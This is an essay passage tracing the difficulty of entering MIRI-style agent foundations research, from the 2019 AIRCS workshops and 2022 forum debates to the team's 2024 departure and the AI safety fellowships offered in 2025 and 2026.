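In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur described applying to MIRI after seeing a post by Buck Shlegeris in February 2019 that urged software engineers to do so. Arthur was a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory who sometimes programmed. He took an online programming quiz and had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, the second of them technical. MIRI then gave him a two-day programming task, and paid him more for two hours of it than a French PhD student earned in a day. It also invited him to one of the AIRCS workshops where it looked for engineers.

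The workshop lasted four days and mixed reasoning exercises with discussions of AI risk. Arthur found it awkward to talk about his feelings in group exercises while the same people were considering him for an internship. He also said openly that he was not convinced the risk was as high as the staff believed. About half a week after the workshop, MIRI turned him down.

Shlegeris, the recruiter in the story, replied under the post that he had expected Arthur to do well on the programming task, and Arthur did. But he had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away, and the workshop confirmed it. Arthur did not recall hearing about this concern before he went, and had assumed that MIRI might be happy to let a good programmer learn the rest on the job.

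Arthur's case raises doubts about James's plan. Arthur already had more training in logic than most people get from a mathematics degree, and Edward Kmett, the Haskell programmer on MIRI's staff, wrote that an expert on logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at the workshop, but Arthur still did not get in. MIRI might have weighed his background differently if he had been applying to do agent foundations. Even then, familiarity with the arguments about AI risk would surely have counted.

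The other applicant, in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, hoped to become a researcher eventually and thought an engineering job would be the easiest way in for a foreigner. They applied on 26 February 2020, just before the pandemic. MIRI promised to get in touch once it could hire again, but the applicant says it never did.

By the end of that year, the software programme was in trouble. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved on to new experiments.

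This could have been good news for mathematicians, since the new directions had taken up much of MIRI's attention. Agent foundations did continue. MIRI picked out two pieces of it as its most interesting public work of 2020:

- Cartesian frames, by Garrabrant, is a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. The boundary depends instead on how one chooses to divide up a situation.
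- Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the true environment may not be among the possibilities one is considering.

Neither Kosoy nor Appel was on Rice's list of research staff in 2019, which suggests that people outside the staff, or very new to it, could still do some of the leading work. But MIRI's leaders looked for something new instead of returning to agent foundations as their main hope. Meanwhile, they expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

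### The argument over entry

*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, a forum post from about January 2022, discussed the difficulty of entering agent foundations and compared the field with machine learning (ML) safety research, which most newcomers were entering by then. The table lists its main points.

| | ML safety | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Good study materials, then a master's degree and a PhD, often with scholarships or loans | No such path; MIRI seemed to have stopped its internships and AIRCS workshops and published much less |
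| Proof of ability | Papers that pass peer review | Forum posts, whose upvotes partly reflect popularity and carry no weight outside the field |
| Mentors and colleagues | Easy to meet at effective altruism events | Hard to find |
| If it does not work out | A well-paid job in industry | Knowledge that few employers want |

Rice estimated that a newcomer would need enough savings to go 3 to 12 months without pay. Three months might be enough for someone who had already read most of the material and made real progress in their spare time, but they would still need another month or two to get funding. A grant was possible, but the credibility needed to get one was probably easier to build in ML safety than in agent foundations. Rice was trying to enter the field despite being largely undecided about whether it mattered.

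Other people in the discussion had similar experiences. One described a session at an effective altruism conference with about twelve tables for different AI safety topics. Almost all were full, but the agent foundations table had two people. The same commenter had suggested to MIRI staff that they set up something like a PhD apprenticeship, but they showed little interest.

The most substantial reply accepted nearly all of these complaints but attributed the problems to the lack of an agreed paradigm in agent foundations. Nobody knew which concepts were right, which skills to teach or how to judge the results, and most people in the field thought most of the others were taking the wrong approach. So there could be no standard textbook, no PhD and no trustworthy equivalent of peer review. MIRI had tried internships and workshops, but according to the reply "the yields just weren't that great",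 at least for producing theorists.

The reply also argued that the lack of a path did some good, because working out what to study and how to judge one's own results is a large part of the job. An easy path would let in people who could not do this.

MIRI's workshop record partly supports the claim about yields. The introductory workshops of 2015 produced few lasting researchers, but about one in five of the outsiders who came to the five small workshops in 2013 later joined the staff, which is a good result. MIRI was able to find theorists for a while, though it may not have known how to train them.

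The argument that a hard path selects the right people is weaker. The original poster answered that the obstacles mainly selected people who had savings or already lived near San Francisco, which seems right. Soares could study for months because he had a salary from Google. Someone equally talented but without savings would have needed a grant or a lot of luck. The poster suggested borrowing from philosophy, which also lacks agreement and teaches a wide range of views in the hope of inspiring some students. The other side did not object to trying, but insisted that copying an ordinary degree course would not serve the purpose, since students would have to learn to build their own paradigms.

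One participant thought newcomers were wasting their time if they tried to engage more with MIRI or collect upvotes. In this participant's view, too many forum posts explained what was wrong with someone else's approach, and it was better to develop a useful new one and publish it where academics would see it. This refines what the commenter had told Rice in 2019, since a steady stream of criticism would count as output but would not show much.

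Another discussion in 2022 was about whether MIRI was trying hard enough. *Have You Tried Hiring People?* collected comments from the blog Astral Codex Ten by people who could not understand why an organisation with plenty of money did not recruit more researchers. They had looked up MIRI's recommended path to a research fellowship, which was to attend at least one research workshop before applying, go to several meetings of the nearest MIRIx group and post interesting ideas on the forum. One critic searched for a workshop and found only a list of old ones, the last of them in 2018.

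So more than three years after the workshops ended, MIRI still listed one as a condition for applying. It had also written on its website that it was hiring less than in recent years, so the outdated instructions may have done little harm to candidates who had no job to apply for. But a newcomer like Soares who followed them would have waited for an invitation that was not coming.

People disagreed about whether the remaining route, the AI Alignment Forum, was easier. The forum accepted very few new members and sent everyone else to LessWrong, sometimes promoting good posts from there. One critic thought this was no easier than travelling to a workshop, because newcomers had to become known on one site before being admitted to another. A defender pointed out that university departments are far more demanding, since they expect several degrees before considering an application.

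The critics had the stronger argument. A degree takes longer but leads to many kinds of jobs, while very few employers had any use for a record of good posts about alignment. One participant thought people overrated the posts even as a way to get MIRI's attention. A software engineer whose technical posts had appeared on the Alignment Forum reported waiting months for MIRI to respond, then receiving one dismissive sentence. The engineer found an ordinary programming job in less than a month.

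A former MIRI employee who had handled recruitment for agent foundations said that MIRI had invested only half-heartedly in recruiting, mainly because it lacked strong management capacity. This agrees with what Shlegeris had told Rice in 2019, and it comes from someone much closer to the hiring of mathematicians. It also explains why money did not help, since MIRI could pay for more researchers but had few people able to guide them.

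### The end of the team at MIRI

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI improved quickly, they grew increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, but decided against both.

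Since then, newcomers have had no such team at MIRI to join. Abram Demski (2024), who might have taught them, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time.

Supporters tried to give the team a new home. In the comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one described setting up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied for a grant for several former MIRI researchers and received only a relatively small amount. Most of the researchers seemed likely to have to apply for money individually. Newcomers seeking grants would then be competing with some of the best-known people in the field.

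The same supporter at first thought the split was a serious mistake, but later saw an advantage in it, because an independent organisation could raise its own money, set its own agenda and not depend on leaders who had lost hope in the work. A MIRI employee wrote that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and considered agent foundations worthwhile on balance, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it.

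### Openings in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has kept hiring, but for other work. According to *Technical Governance Researcher*, a MIRI job advertisement still listed in May 2026, the organization turned from alignment research towards communications and AI governance in the summer of 2023. MIRI also planned to expand its communications staff in 2026, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. One communications job offered between $80,000 and $160,000 a year.

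MIRI's technical governance team studies how governments could monitor or halt the development of advanced AI. The team planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026, which paid $1,200 a week and was mostly remote, with an opening week in Berkeley. Fellows could choose projects such as how to detect whether a set of computer chips is training an AI system, or what legal powers a US president has to stop AI development. One of the main aims was to find people to hire, as it was for the 2013 workshops, but for governance work rather than mathematics.

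MIRI's *Careers* page for the team also sends early-career researchers to several outside programmes where its staff mentor, including MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. During the 2022 debate about entry, someone involved in MATS hoped it would grow into a good route for theorists, including those who wanted to work in MIRI's style. MATS has since grown, and for summer 2026 it planned to pair 120 fellows with mentors for twelve weeks of full-time research, with a six-month extension for some. MIRI's own summer programme had a quarter as many places in 2018. But the MATS announcement named mentors from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and offered projects in alignment or governance generally.

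A would-be theorist can therefore learn less from a programme's size than from its list of mentors. In 2022 newcomers could reach two of the mathematicians on Rice's list through such programmes, even if MIRI had no vacancy. Benson-Tilsen was due to mentor at PIBBSS, a summer fellowship, and one researcher recalled working under Demski through a scheme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

People willing to consider AI safety more broadly have far more options than in 2013. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), updated in November, lists programmes that accept people from outside universities and AI companies and either pay them, cover their costs or charge nothing. Most don't require a PhD or previous machine learning publications. Application windows are short and open once or twice a year, so cleverhack advises filling in expression-of-interest forms in the meantime.

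The best-paid option is for experienced mathematicians. In late 2026 Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, among others, to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applicants did not need to know machine learning. One of the possible mentors was Evan Hubinger, who had joined MIRI in 2019. But residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have set, and the residency is for people who have already led ambitious technical work, so Soares would not have qualified in 2013.

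MIRI's website could still mislead someone looking for the old route. In November 2025 it had an undated page, *Get Involved With Our Research*, that invited researchers to do theoretical work in computer science, logic and mathematics and suggested they join the discussion on the Alignment Forum. The page was probably out of date, because the invitation conflicts with everything MIRI had announced since 2024.
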